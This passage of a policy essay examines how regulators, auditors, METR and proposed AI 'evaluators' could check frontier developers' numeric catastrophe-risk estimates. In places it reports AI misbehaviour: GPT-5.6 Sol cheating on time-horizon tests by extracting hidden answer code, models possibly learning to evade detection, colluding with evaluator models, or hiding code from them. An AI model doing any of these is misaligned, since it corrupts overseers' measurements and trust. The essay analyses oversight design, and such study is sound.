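METR came closest to making its own estimate in the autumn. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version that METR read. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been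 more informative than "less than two".

The wording matters because a doubling is part of Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The two organisations had almost the same figures but disagreed about what to conclude from them, which is much easier to see when both sides use numbers. But to get from the speed-up to a probability of catastrophe, METR would also have had to estimate how often faster research leads to disaster.

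Outsiders can't repeat the calculation with the full evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its overall conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It noted that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read it differently.

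These reviews also arrive late. METR published its criticism of the February report in May, after Anthropic had released the more capable Mythos Preview. Its review of the August report's section on automated research came out on 5 November and covered the models of 15 July. A regulator that wanted a second estimate before release would need another team to start much earlier.

### METR's tests of an OpenAI model

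In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rather than reviewing a company risk report (METR 2026). OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a version without safeguards, access to the model's raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about risk.

METR tried to measure the model's time horizon. This is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer, so the result depended on how METR scored those attempts.

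| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40) |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

One scoring choice changed the estimate more than twentyfold, and METR considered none of the figures robust. It relied instead on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. A second team has to make the same kind of judgment calls as the first, so its estimate is useful mainly if the team explains how it made them.

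METR also found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, since it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. The same clean test record could therefore lead one estimator to raise its estimate of the risk and another to lower it.

### Assurance levels for audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for how much confidence an outside check deserves. It recommends that auditors use secure access to non-public information to verify developers' safety claims and judge their practices against standards. An audit would cover the whole company, including internal use of models and protection against theft, because a model can cause harm without being publicly released.

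The scale has four AI Assurance Levels. At AAL-1, which matches best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risk across the organisation. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

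For Model X, an AAL-1 auditor might accept the developer's statement that safeguards stop 95 percent of misuse, while an AAL-2 auditor might inspect the records behind it. Either could improve an input to the 0.3 percent estimate, but neither would have to make a new estimate. Even if an AAL-4 audit confirmed that the company honestly believed its figure, the figure could still be wrong.

Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own metrics instead of checking only the company's, so an auditor could make a second estimate. They also want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to expire automatically when those conditions change. For example, a probability for Model X could expire when the developer loosened a safeguard.

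In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), Cotra warned that people were talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science could support it. Companies don't make standardised claims about loss of control that someone could confirm or refute, and training may only teach models to do well on alignment tests. A numeric estimate for a defined event would fix part of the first problem by giving the auditor a precise claim, but it would not fix the second, because the developer and the auditor would both be relying on test results that might mean little.

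### Abaluck's AI forecasters

Abaluck's proposal goes furthest towards routine re-estimation. A government agency or its contractor would run AI systems, called "evaluators", to forecast the risk at every frontier developer. The evaluators could read the company's code, training runs and research notes but not change them. Each would independently forecast specific disasters over periods of up to a year, assuming the company continued its current and planned work, and a dashboard would show the regulator the results.

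Abaluck prefers forecasts to capability thresholds because a test may detect a dangerous ability only after the model has it. Under Abaluck's proposal, companies above a certain size would have to keep auditable records, give the evaluators access, and get authorisation for training runs and releases whose forecast risk exceeded a limit. Abaluck thinks the most natural response to a breach is to pause frontier development, perhaps followed by an extensive audit by people.

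The pause would end when the forecast risk *given resumption* had fallen for a fixed period. Without that condition, the pause could end too early. Suppose the limit for a biological disaster is 1 percent within 12 months, and the forecast for a planned model rises to 1.5 percent. Once the regulator pauses the work, the chance of a disaster from that model drops close to zero because nobody can use it. If the regulator went by that number, it would lift the pause immediately and the risk would return to 1.5 percent. The forecast given resumption falls only if something has changed, such as the safeguards.

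A conditional forecast can still mislead. Suppose a new model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and releasing it carries a 2 percent risk of disaster if it is dangerous and none if it is safe. If the regulator made the developer release the model regardless, the risk would be 0.2 percent. Now suppose the developer always releases a safe model but releases a dangerous one only a tenth of the time. About 1.1 percent of released models would then be dangerous, and the risk would be only 0.022 percent. A forecast "given release" would therefore be about nine times lower, partly because it relies on the developer's good judgment. Evaluators with inside access would already know much of what the developer knows, which would narrow the gap. Abaluck acknowledges that regulators would ideally want to know how each intervention changes the risk, but thinks those forecasts would depend heavily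 on the details of the intervention.

A developer's model might collude with an evaluator by offering it something in return for a misleading forecast. Abaluck would use several evaluators built on models from different sources, hide their identities from the developers, and respond harshly to any communication between the two sides. But only a few companies make models good enough for the job, so a developer could guess which ones the regulator was using. Similar training could also give the evaluators the same blind spots, which would make their agreement weak evidence.

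If a Claude model read OpenAI's code through Anthropic's ordinary service, Anthropic might learn its rival's methods. Abaluck would therefore run the evaluators in secure environments without outbound network access, and they would output only probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator. This protects trade secrets, but the public could not see the reasoning or dispute it, as with METR's redacted evidence.

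Abaluck wants heavy penalties for companies that hide information from evaluators, and regular audits to check that the evaluators receive complete records. Models might also hide code from the evaluators without their developer's knowledge. Abaluck doubts that anyone can entirely prevent this, and suggests that evaluators allow for it in their forecasts and that regulators restrict any model caught doing it.

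### How well do AI systems forecast?

Until the evaluators matched skilled human forecasters, Abaluck would not use them on their own but would add less frequent forecasts by superforecasters. His evidence comes from ForecastBench, a public test in which AI systems predict future events. It uses the Brier score, the quadratic penalty, so lower scores are better.

The newest human forecasts available to him were from July 2024, so he used two models to compare them with AI systems from 2025–26. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had answered the 2024 questions and GPT-4.1 the later ones, and in the six rounds that both answered, GPT-4.1 scored about 0.015 better. He used that difference to put both periods on one scale. To avoid rewarding luck, he also picked the "best" model in each round using only results from earlier rounds.

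When Abaluck wrote in June 2026, the best AI systems had improved significantly since 2024 and were about as accurate as the median member of the public, but they were still less accurate than proven superforecasters. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so the gap may have narrowed or closed. The comparison also depends on one set of questions that people answered more than two years ago. Evaluators would also have an advantage that ForecastBench doesn't measure, because they could read information that outside superforecasters don't see.

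A model that beat superforecasters on this test might still be poor at forecasting catastrophes. Reporting a 1 percent risk as 0.1 percent worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.000081, about 1/185 of the difference between the scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A system could therefore consistently understate rare disasters tenfold with almost no effect on its ranking.

Abaluck would therefore also check the evaluators on events that happen more often than disasters. They could forecast, for example, how much a model's release will change the company's valuation, or how much a new model can speed up the training of another. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview sped up the training of a small neural network about 52-fold, compared with fourfold for a skilled person. Other tests might cover troubleshooting in a biology laboratory or persuading people to buy a product. These events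 resolve soon enough to show whether inside information helps, but they don't test the link from a benchmark to a disaster.

An evaluator would also have to judge whether a company's safety measures are likely to work. ForecastBench doesn't test that skill, so a regulator shouldn't assume that a system with a good score on it can also judge safety measures well.

### How two teams could contest one estimate

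A regulator could combine human and AI forecasters in an adversarial review, in which a second team tries to show that the developer's figure is wrong. Both teams would first agree on the event, using something like Abaluck's five-part template. They would then submit their estimates at the same time, so neither could adjust its figure after seeing the other's.

The invented estimate for Model X might look like this. Multiplying the steps gives the expected number of attacks a year, which is so small here that it almost equals the chance of at least one attack that year.

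| Step | Developer | Second team | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that try to use Model X for a major attack | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Share that get past the safeguards | 5% | 20% | 4 |
| Chance that their attack succeeds | 2% | 3% | 1.5 |
| Chance that a success costs over $1 billion | 30% | 30% | 1 |
| Result per year | 0.3% | 3.6% | 12 |

The totals differ twelvefold, and the largest disagreement is about the safeguards, which testers can investigate directly. If 12 out of 100 skilled testers got past the safeguards, both teams could adopt 12 percent, and their totals would become 0.72 and 2.16 percent. The gap would shrink to threefold without either team changing its assumptions about criminals. The regulator could then ask intelligence agencies about the number of groups.

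Anthropic's August report would be a convenient place for a second team to start, because it divides its case on misalignment into eight numbered claims. One is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", which the report supports with four narrower claims. The second team could put a probability on each claim and publish the ones it disputed. The report includes a review of the case by Claude, but a company's own model is hardly an independent critic.

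The regulator should decide in advance what happens if the teams still disagree. Averaging their estimates can reward a developer for reporting a low figure. If the developer reports 0.3 percent and the other team reports 3.6 percent, the geometric mean, a natural average for estimates that differ by large factors, is about 1 percent. If the developer had reported 0.03 percent instead, the mean would have been about 0.33 percent, so a developer facing a 0.5 percent limit could get under it by understating its estimate.

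Using the higher figure removes that incentive, because a developer gains nothing by going below the second team's estimate. But it gives the second team a lot of power, and a team that feared blame for a disaster might estimate too high. A workable compromise would be to use the higher figure provisionally and, whenever the two totals differ more than threefold, give the teams a fixed period to test the step where their estimates differ by the largest ratio. The regulator could also record how each team's estimates compared with the test results, and stop hiring second teams that were always too pessimistic.

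A large gap between a developer's estimate and a second estimate shouldn't count as proof of bad faith. In Halstead and Righetti's worm study, estimates differed ninefold among people who had no stake in a model's release.

### Access, independence and pay

A second team needs to see enough to make its own estimate, and it must be free to publish that estimate even if it is unwelcome. Under its recent agreements, METR's freedom to publish has varied considerably.

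| METR's work in 2026 | Company | Company's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot on several developers, February to March | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | No right to approve the industry-wide report |
| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | OpenAI | Could block conclusions that depended on non-public information |
| Review of misalignment risk, October | Anthropic | Could veto or redact; made no redactions |
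| Assessment of AI research, November | Anthropic | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |

The companies have not obviously abused these powers. OpenAI's review did not lead METR to change any conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. It gave a similar warning about its pilot, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on Anthropic's internal report, which is enough to criticise an argument but seldom enough to rebuild the estimate.

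Evaluators' access is improving. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but thought the terms fell short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. Six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.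 Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Apollo would still find it hard to publish an employee's private estimate that a risk was ten times the official figure.

Evaluators who depend on a developer's money have a reason to please it. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it accepts model access and computing credits from companies. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, observe waiting periods before moving between auditing and industry, and work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for a friendly auditor. They also propose a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one that supervises accounting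 firms in the US, and payment schemes that make auditors less dependent on the companies they check. In one such scheme, developers would pay a levy to the regulator, which would choose and pay the second team. Voluntary arrangements can also go unused. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, had the power to request an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

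Second teams also need employees who feel able to talk to them, so OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni matters. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) described reports on 2 October that some material may have gone to an outside AI-safety organisation. A week later OpenAI called the researchers' conduct a breach of trust, but gave no details beyond finding that they had broken its rules on sensitive information.

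The researchers dispute this. According to Chan, Korbak said that talking to METR was part of his job and that the company never explained what he had done wrong. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, which the company denies. In the letter, the three also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors inside the company.

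The public evidence doesn't show which account is right, and both could be partly true if the company and its staff understood the rules on METR differently. California's whistleblower protections might not help here, because they mainly cover reports to the authorities rather than conversations with a private evaluator. A law that required a second estimate could name the evaluator as someone with whom staff may lawfully share what they know.

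## Do regulators have the expertise to challenge the figure?

When a developer and a second team disagree about a risk, a public official has to decide what to do. Developers employ many of the people who understand frontier models best, so the official starts at a disadvantage. But governments know things about attackers and their targets that developers don't, and a good estimate needs both kinds of knowledge.

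### Two halves of one estimate

In the invented estimate for Model X, the developer expects ten criminal groups to attempt a major cyberattack. It has tested its safeguards and has good reason to think that 5 percent of such groups would get past them, but it is guessing at the number of groups and their chance of success. Suppose that an intelligence agency is tracking 40 such groups, and that government inspectors, who have seen how poorly some power companies protect their networks, put the chance of success at 4 percent. Neither the agency nor the inspectors have examined the safeguards, so they guess that 20 percent of groups would get past them.

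| Step | Developer alone | Government alone | Best inputs from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that try a major attack with Model X | 10 (guess) | 40 | 40 |
| Share that get past the safeguards | 5% | 20% (guess) | 5% |
| Chance that their attack succeeds | 2% (guess) | 4% | 4% |
| Chance that a success costs over $1 billion | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Chance of at least one such attack in a year | 0.3% | about 9% | about 2.4% |

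The developer's figure is eight times too low and the government's nearly four times too high, although both sides reported honestly.

The knowledge needed to estimate the risk isn't neatly split between developers and government. An attacker's chance of success depends partly on the model's skill, which the developer has measured, and a developer that monitors its service may notice some attackers before the police do. Still, OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists expertise in cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear defence, along with secure computing environments, among the strengths the US can build on.

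Some of the knowledge needed to check the figure is held by neither the developer nor the AI agency. *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (Howell, 2026) argues that managing AI risks in the industries that use it matters as much as managing the risks of frontier models, and that developers can't do this alone. Banks, hospitals and power companies know which of their systems are easy to break into, so their regulators might be better than an AI agency at correcting the estimated chance that an attack succeeds.

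An intelligence agency also can't give a private company the names of 40 groups without endangering its sources. It could share only the number, or a range such as 30 to 50, but the developer would then be relying on an input it couldn't check.

### The agencies that would receive estimates

Of the six bodies most likely to receive estimates, only the EU AI Office can obtain access to a model without the developer's consent.

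| Body | Relevant knowledge | Access to models | What it can do about a doubtful estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Independent scientific panel | Can demand it | Evaluate the model, order changes, seek fines |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Threats to the state's infrastructure | Not required by SB 53 | Alert the attorney general |
| New York Department of Financial Services | Risk and security at banks and insurers | Not required by the RAISE Act | Consider further reporting rules |
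| Illinois emergency agency | Disasters and nuclear safety | Not required by SB 315 | Recommend changes to the law |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Tests of frontier models | By agreement | Advise other officials |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests of frontier models | By agreement | Advise ministers |

The AI Act gives the EU AI Office a scientific panel of independent experts. Panel members can alert the Office if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and the Commission can appoint them to evaluate a model on its behalf. The Office therefore doesn't have to employ every risk modeller it needs.

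The EU AI Office can't challenge a risk estimate for leaving out an incident the Office never heard about. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* discusses two incidents from 2026. OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a public store of software packages, and it hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks uncertainty about which incidents the law covers may be part of the reason for the lack of reporting.

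California's Office of Emergency Services is better equipped to assess threats than developers' safeguards. According to the California Senate Budget Committee, it oversees the state's cybersecurity centre and its threat assessment system. Section 11549.65 of the California Government Code also requires the office to analyse, as appropriate, the threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure, including any that could cause mass casualties. Staff who had done that analysis could judge whether a developer's estimate of the number of attackers was plausible, but they would struggle to judge its safeguards. The committee puts the agency's budget at $3 billion, but the agency also handles disaster recovery, emergency communications and a large portfolio of grants, so the total is a poor guide to how many staff could understand a risk model.

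New York's Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers, so its examiners are used to companies that calculate their own risk, and they know how well the state's banks protect themselves. The department's new AI office will still need people who understand frontier models. The Illinois agency runs the state's nuclear safety programme and its disaster response, but for AI developers it will depend heavily on outside auditors, who check compliance rather than probabilities.

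CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, has more direct experience of the models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that CAISI has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to evaluate models before release. But the federal framework for assessing these risks is voluntary, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that only concern for their reputation and public scrutiny push companies to follow it. The government can still act by other means, as it did in June when it used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. But that power belongs to export officials, so CAISI's testers, who are best able to judge an estimate, can't act on it themselves.

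*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) proposes that the US replace voluntary testing with mandatory vetting that determines whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI's blueprint lists developers' existing partnerships with CAISI among the building blocks of a federal framework. If Congress required developers to submit estimates to CAISI, it would also have to fund enough testers to examine them, or the requirement would achieve little.

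### Acting on what arrives

The best guide to how California might handle these reports is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Its title comes from an approach set out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Under SB 53, the state trusts developers to design their own risk management, because they have much of the technical expertise, and public bodies verify what the developers claim. Singer and colleagues conclude that California will need to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also think early choices, such as how detailed safety frameworks should be and how officials sort incident reports by urgency, will shape the state's approach for years.

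Regulators would also need to sort numeric estimates to decide which ones need expert review. If a developer reported a 0.3 percent risk in one quarter and 3 percent in the next, someone at the Office of Emergency Services would have to notice the change and know whom to call. The office could adopt a simple rule that any threefold rise goes to a specialist within a few days.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, defends a modest role for the agencies. Bailey considers mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. If developers publish their claims, outside researchers can do some of the checking that an agency can't. This works for the summaries that companies publish with new models. But state agencies keep the companies' reports on internal use confidential, so the agency may be the only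 outsider that reads them.

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents recommendations that California set baseline standards for AI companies, require independent testing at every stage of a model's development and use, and gain the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These changes may soon demand more of state officials, who have three months between the summaries they read but might have only hours to decide on a shutdown.

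### Hiring, borrowing and charging

The most direct remedy is for governments to hire their own experts. *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, argues that institutions take so long to build that governments should start before they know how AI will develop. A proposed California ballot measure would create an independent AI Safety Commission with authority over frontier companies (Legislative Analyst's Office, January 2026).

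Such a body might not need to be very large. Suppose five developers each report on four risks, with two scenarios per risk, for a total of 40. SaferAI's method takes weeks or months, so if one team needs two months per scenario, redoing all 40 every six months would take 14 teams. If the regulator made every developer use the same eight scenarios, three teams could estimate the shared parts, though testers would still have to examine each company's safeguards separately.

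The people in those teams would have attractive job offers elsewhere. Among the contributors to the Carnegie report, Michael Chen now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar at Anthropic and Dean Ball at OpenAI. Their moves show that regulators and developers recruit from the same small group, not that anyone favoured a company.

An agency could instead borrow staff from developers for a year or two. This risks regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. An OpenAI engineer on loan shouldn't review OpenAI's estimate. Reviewing Anthropic's would also be a problem, because the engineer would learn a rival's methods and might benefit from finding its model too dangerous. Borrowed staff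 could more safely build the common scenarios or train permanent employees.

Charging developers fees would pay for better salaries. New York's Department of Financial Services already covers much of its cost by charging the companies it supervises, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from licence holders. A $50 million AI team, split equally among five developers, would cost each $10 million. That would be 2 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million but 0.02 percent for one with $50 billion, so a fee based on revenue would be fairer. The fee shouldn't rise with the reported risk, because that would give developers another reason to report a low number. An agency funded by only five developers would also be vulnerable if one of them moved or threatened to.

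### Private governance in place of a central regulator

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025), written before Ball joined OpenAI, argues against a central regulator. Ball thinks ordinary regulation and standard-setting would adapt too slowly, because a capability that is expensive today can be about ten times cheaper within a year. Under Ball's scheme, the government would authorise several private bodies to certify that developers meet a heightened standard of care. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and verification methods. Developers that chose to join would be protected from tort suits over customers' misuse of their models.

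Competition among private bodies could be useful because nobody yet knows the best way to produce numeric estimates. One body might use SaferAI's detailed risk models and another might rely on forecasters, and a regulator could compare their results on incidents that happen often enough to count. A private body could also let developers share safety information that antitrust law might stop them from exchanging directly.

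But developers would have a reason to choose whichever certifier produced the lowest estimates. Ball includes safeguards against this, but the government would still need enough expertise to recognise a lax certifier. That would take a smaller team than a full regulator needs, though its work would be harder in one respect, because it would have to judge the estimate through someone else's assessment of it. The liability protection also gives developers less reason to be careful. If a certified developer underestimated how often its safeguards fail, victims of an attack by one of its customers might be unable to sue it. This would matter less for the largest disasters, since the developer couldn't pay the damages anyway.

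Ball also notes that only a few firms build frontier models, so governments can keep track of them without a massive increase in capacity. This supports the case for a public regulator at least as much as the case for private governance.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) starts from the opposite position. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI proposes that the government provide assurance first and hand it over gradually if a healthy private market develops, while always keeping the authority to act when private verifiers fail. Under ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), government examiners would do the main work at first, while accrediting and supervising private verifiers. In the final phase, the government would assign one verifier to each area of risk, so developers couldn't shop around for verifiers. If the same verifier handled cyber risk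 at every company, it could also compare their estimates directly. However, the government would need skilled examiners immediately, before private verifiers could share the work.

California is developing a mixture of the two. In September Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (Governor of California, 2026) describes ideas that he then asked experts to consider, including placing a verification organisation inside each frontier company and verifying developers' risk assessments against standards that a verification organisation considered adequate. Under the second idea, the verifier would have influenced the standard as well as applied it. The November recommendations would have the state set baseline standards.

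That change makes the state's expertise more important. A baseline standard for estimates could specify the time period, the scenarios and the treatment of safeguards, which would leave verifiers much less freedom to produce a convenient number. Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls of mandatory audits.

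### Sharing expertise across borders

Agencies could also pool what they know. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. New York could then examine a developer's calculations while California checked the developer's assumptions about attacks on infrastructure. Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows EU regulators to share confidential information with foreign counterparts that have agreed to protect it.

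Sharing would help most where one government has seen something another has not. An Australian official who investigated the health portal breach could describe it to the EU AI Office even if OpenAI had not done so. The UK institute and CAISI could also split the testing of a new model, with one examining cyberattacks and the other biological weapons.

The obstacles are mainly political. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* (2026) suggests pooling knowledge from AI companies, research groups and foreign bodies such as the UK institute, but says it is hard to imagine President Trump giving up the power that comes from controlling frontier models. Governments also guard their intelligence on hostile groups. The UK might share its test results with Brussels but refuse to reveal how many groups it was tracking, so the shared estimate would still depend on a guess about attackers.

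### What a small team can still do

An agency with few modellers can begin by checking what a figure covers. Model Z's developer made six choices that together cut its estimate from 3 percent to 0.05 percent. An official with a standard form could spot three of them without any knowledge of AI: the missing loss-of-control scenarios, the six-month period and the use of a median instead of a mean. Reversing those three would multiply the figure by 7.5, to about 0.4 percent. The agency would need specialists to detect the other three, which account for the remaining eightfold difference.

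It can also ask the developer for sensitivity tests, which show how the result changes when an input changes. Suppose the limit is 0.5 percent a year and Model X's developer reports 0.3 percent. Instead of building a rival model, the official could ask how bad the safeguards would have to be for the estimate to reach the limit. The answer is

5% × 0.5 / 0.3 ≈ 8.3%.

The agency could then spend its small budget on testing whether more than 8.3 percent of skilled groups get through. The same question about the number of groups gives a limit of 17, and an intelligence agency might be able to say whether the real number is higher without revealing it. If both inputs could plausibly be worse at once, the official should ask for that combination too, since each might stay under its own limit while the total went over.

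Comparing developers' estimates is another easy check. The number of groups planning a major attack doesn't depend on which company is estimating it, so five companies with similar models should report similar figures. If four companies reported between 30 and 50 groups and the fifth reported five, the agency could ask the fifth to explain. Researchers exposed the German banks in much the same way, by comparing different banks' estimates for the same borrower.

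Comparing developers' estimates can't reveal an error that all of them make. If all five developers took the number of groups from the same report on cybercrime, their figures would agree even if the report had missed most of the groups. The government could avoid this by supplying the number, for instance by telling all developers to assume 40 groups. Officials would then be responsible for an input they understand and could concentrate their questions on the safeguards.

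## What are the objections to requiring a number at all?

Some critics doubt that a numeric risk estimate means anything, in which case an official could not meaningfully test its inputs or compare it with other companies' figures. Others accept that a careful figure might be informative but expect that requiring one would do harm, for example by misleading readers or tying up safety staff. Several of these objections apply to any written estimate, while others apply only to a limit on how high the estimate may be.

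### Do the figures have any basis?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on their site Normal Tech, that governments shouldn't act on estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity. They write that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

One way to estimate a risk is to count similar cases. A car insurer looks at accidents among comparable drivers, and choosing a different comparison group might change the result by 20 percent. No past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough for this method to work. Another way is to reason from a reliable theory. Scientists can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls as energy rises, but nobody has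 such a theory of technological progress and government. That leaves personal judgment, and in a large forecasting tournament in 2022, forecasters' judgments differed more than a hundredfold.

A forecaster might still ask for trust because of a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor answer with a thought experiment. Forecaster F always gives the true probability. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below a floor, ε, of 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F's average advantage per question is of the order of ε² under the logarithmic rule and ε³ under the Brier score. Chance variation in an average of N scores shrinks only with the square root of N, so telling the two apart takes roughly

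N ≈ 1/ε⁴ (logarithmic) or N ≈ 1/ε⁶ (Brier),

which is a hundred million questions or a trillion. A forecaster could therefore greatly overstate rare risks without anyone noticing from the record.

This calculation assumes that F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same questions, and the scorer counted only events with a true probability below 1 percent, it would need only about 1,000 questions under the logarithmic rule. Suitable questions exist, such as whether a particular hospital will suffer a ransomware attack next week. But with a floor of one in a million, the scorer would need about 10 million questions, so the objection holds for the rarest disasters.

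Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't apply to narrower estimates. For ransomware, police and company records provide comparable cases. Extrapolating from many small cyberattacks to a large one resembles the asteroid method, except that criminals, unlike asteroids, change their behaviour. But SaferAI's method requires specialists to judge how much a model with a given test score helps a real gang, and the argument applies fully to that step. In estimates of loss of control, it applies to nearly every step.

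They also suspect that forecasts of extinction are too high, partly because people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to become forecasters. They set aside reasons the forecasts might be too low because advocates use high estimates to justify restricting people's freedom, and they think those advocates bear the burden of proof. A developer, however, would use a low estimate to justify exposing other people to danger, so by the same reasoning the developer should have to defend that estimate.

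Narayanan and Kapoor's deeper concern is legitimacy. A government that restricts the release of open models, for example, must be able to explain why to the people who lose by it, and a guess is not enough. A duty to report restricts developers much less than a ban does. It could also provide the explanation, because a published risk model would contain the clear account of process and evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasts to include. One reader commented under the essay that if forecasts are so unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger.

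Their warning about arithmetic still holds despite these replies. An official who multiplies a guessed 1 percent risk by 8 billion people gets 80 million expected deaths, a figure that would justify almost any policy but is no more reliable than the guess.

### Dangers that nobody has listed

A risk model covers only the scenarios that someone thought of. If its estimates for those scenarios are right, their total is a lower bound on the risk, but readers will probably take it as a best guess.

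*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) makes the argument by comparing frontier AI with medicine. Regulators who worry that a new drug might damage the liver already know what liver damage looks like and what it costs, so they only need to find out how often it happens. With frontier AI, analysts can't list the possible harms, and a probability means little when nobody can describe the event it refers to. People also tend to infer future dangers only from past ones.

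Carpenter and colleagues propose a partial remedy based on a US government exercise for terrorism insurers. In one year's form, the government described a car bomb containing 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium at a named street corner in Atlanta, down to the wind speed, and asked each insurer to estimate its losses. They suggest that one team regularly write AI disaster scenarios in similar detail and that insurance underwriters independently estimate the probability and cost of each. Each round would identify some events that no one had imagined. The process can also reduce exaggerated fears, because underwriters who work through a frightening scenario may give it a very low probability. Carpenter and colleagues concede that it can't eliminate the underlying ambiguity.

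Two independent teams could estimate how many scenarios they had missed, using a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose one team lists 12 ways that Model X could cause a catastrophe, a second lists 10, and six appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios. If it also found half of all scenarios, there are 20 in total. The teams have listed 16 between them, so they missed four. Teams that think alike will share more scenarios, which makes the estimate too low, and the estimate doesn't show how deadly the missed scenarios are.

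The gap remains, but a reporting form can make it visible by requiring the words "at least" before the total and a list of the dangers the developer considered and left out.

### False confidence and the 1975 reactor study

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study of reactor accidents in 1975. Its press release put the yearly chance of a person living near a plant dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion. After Congressman Morris Udall expressed misgivings, the commission asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study.

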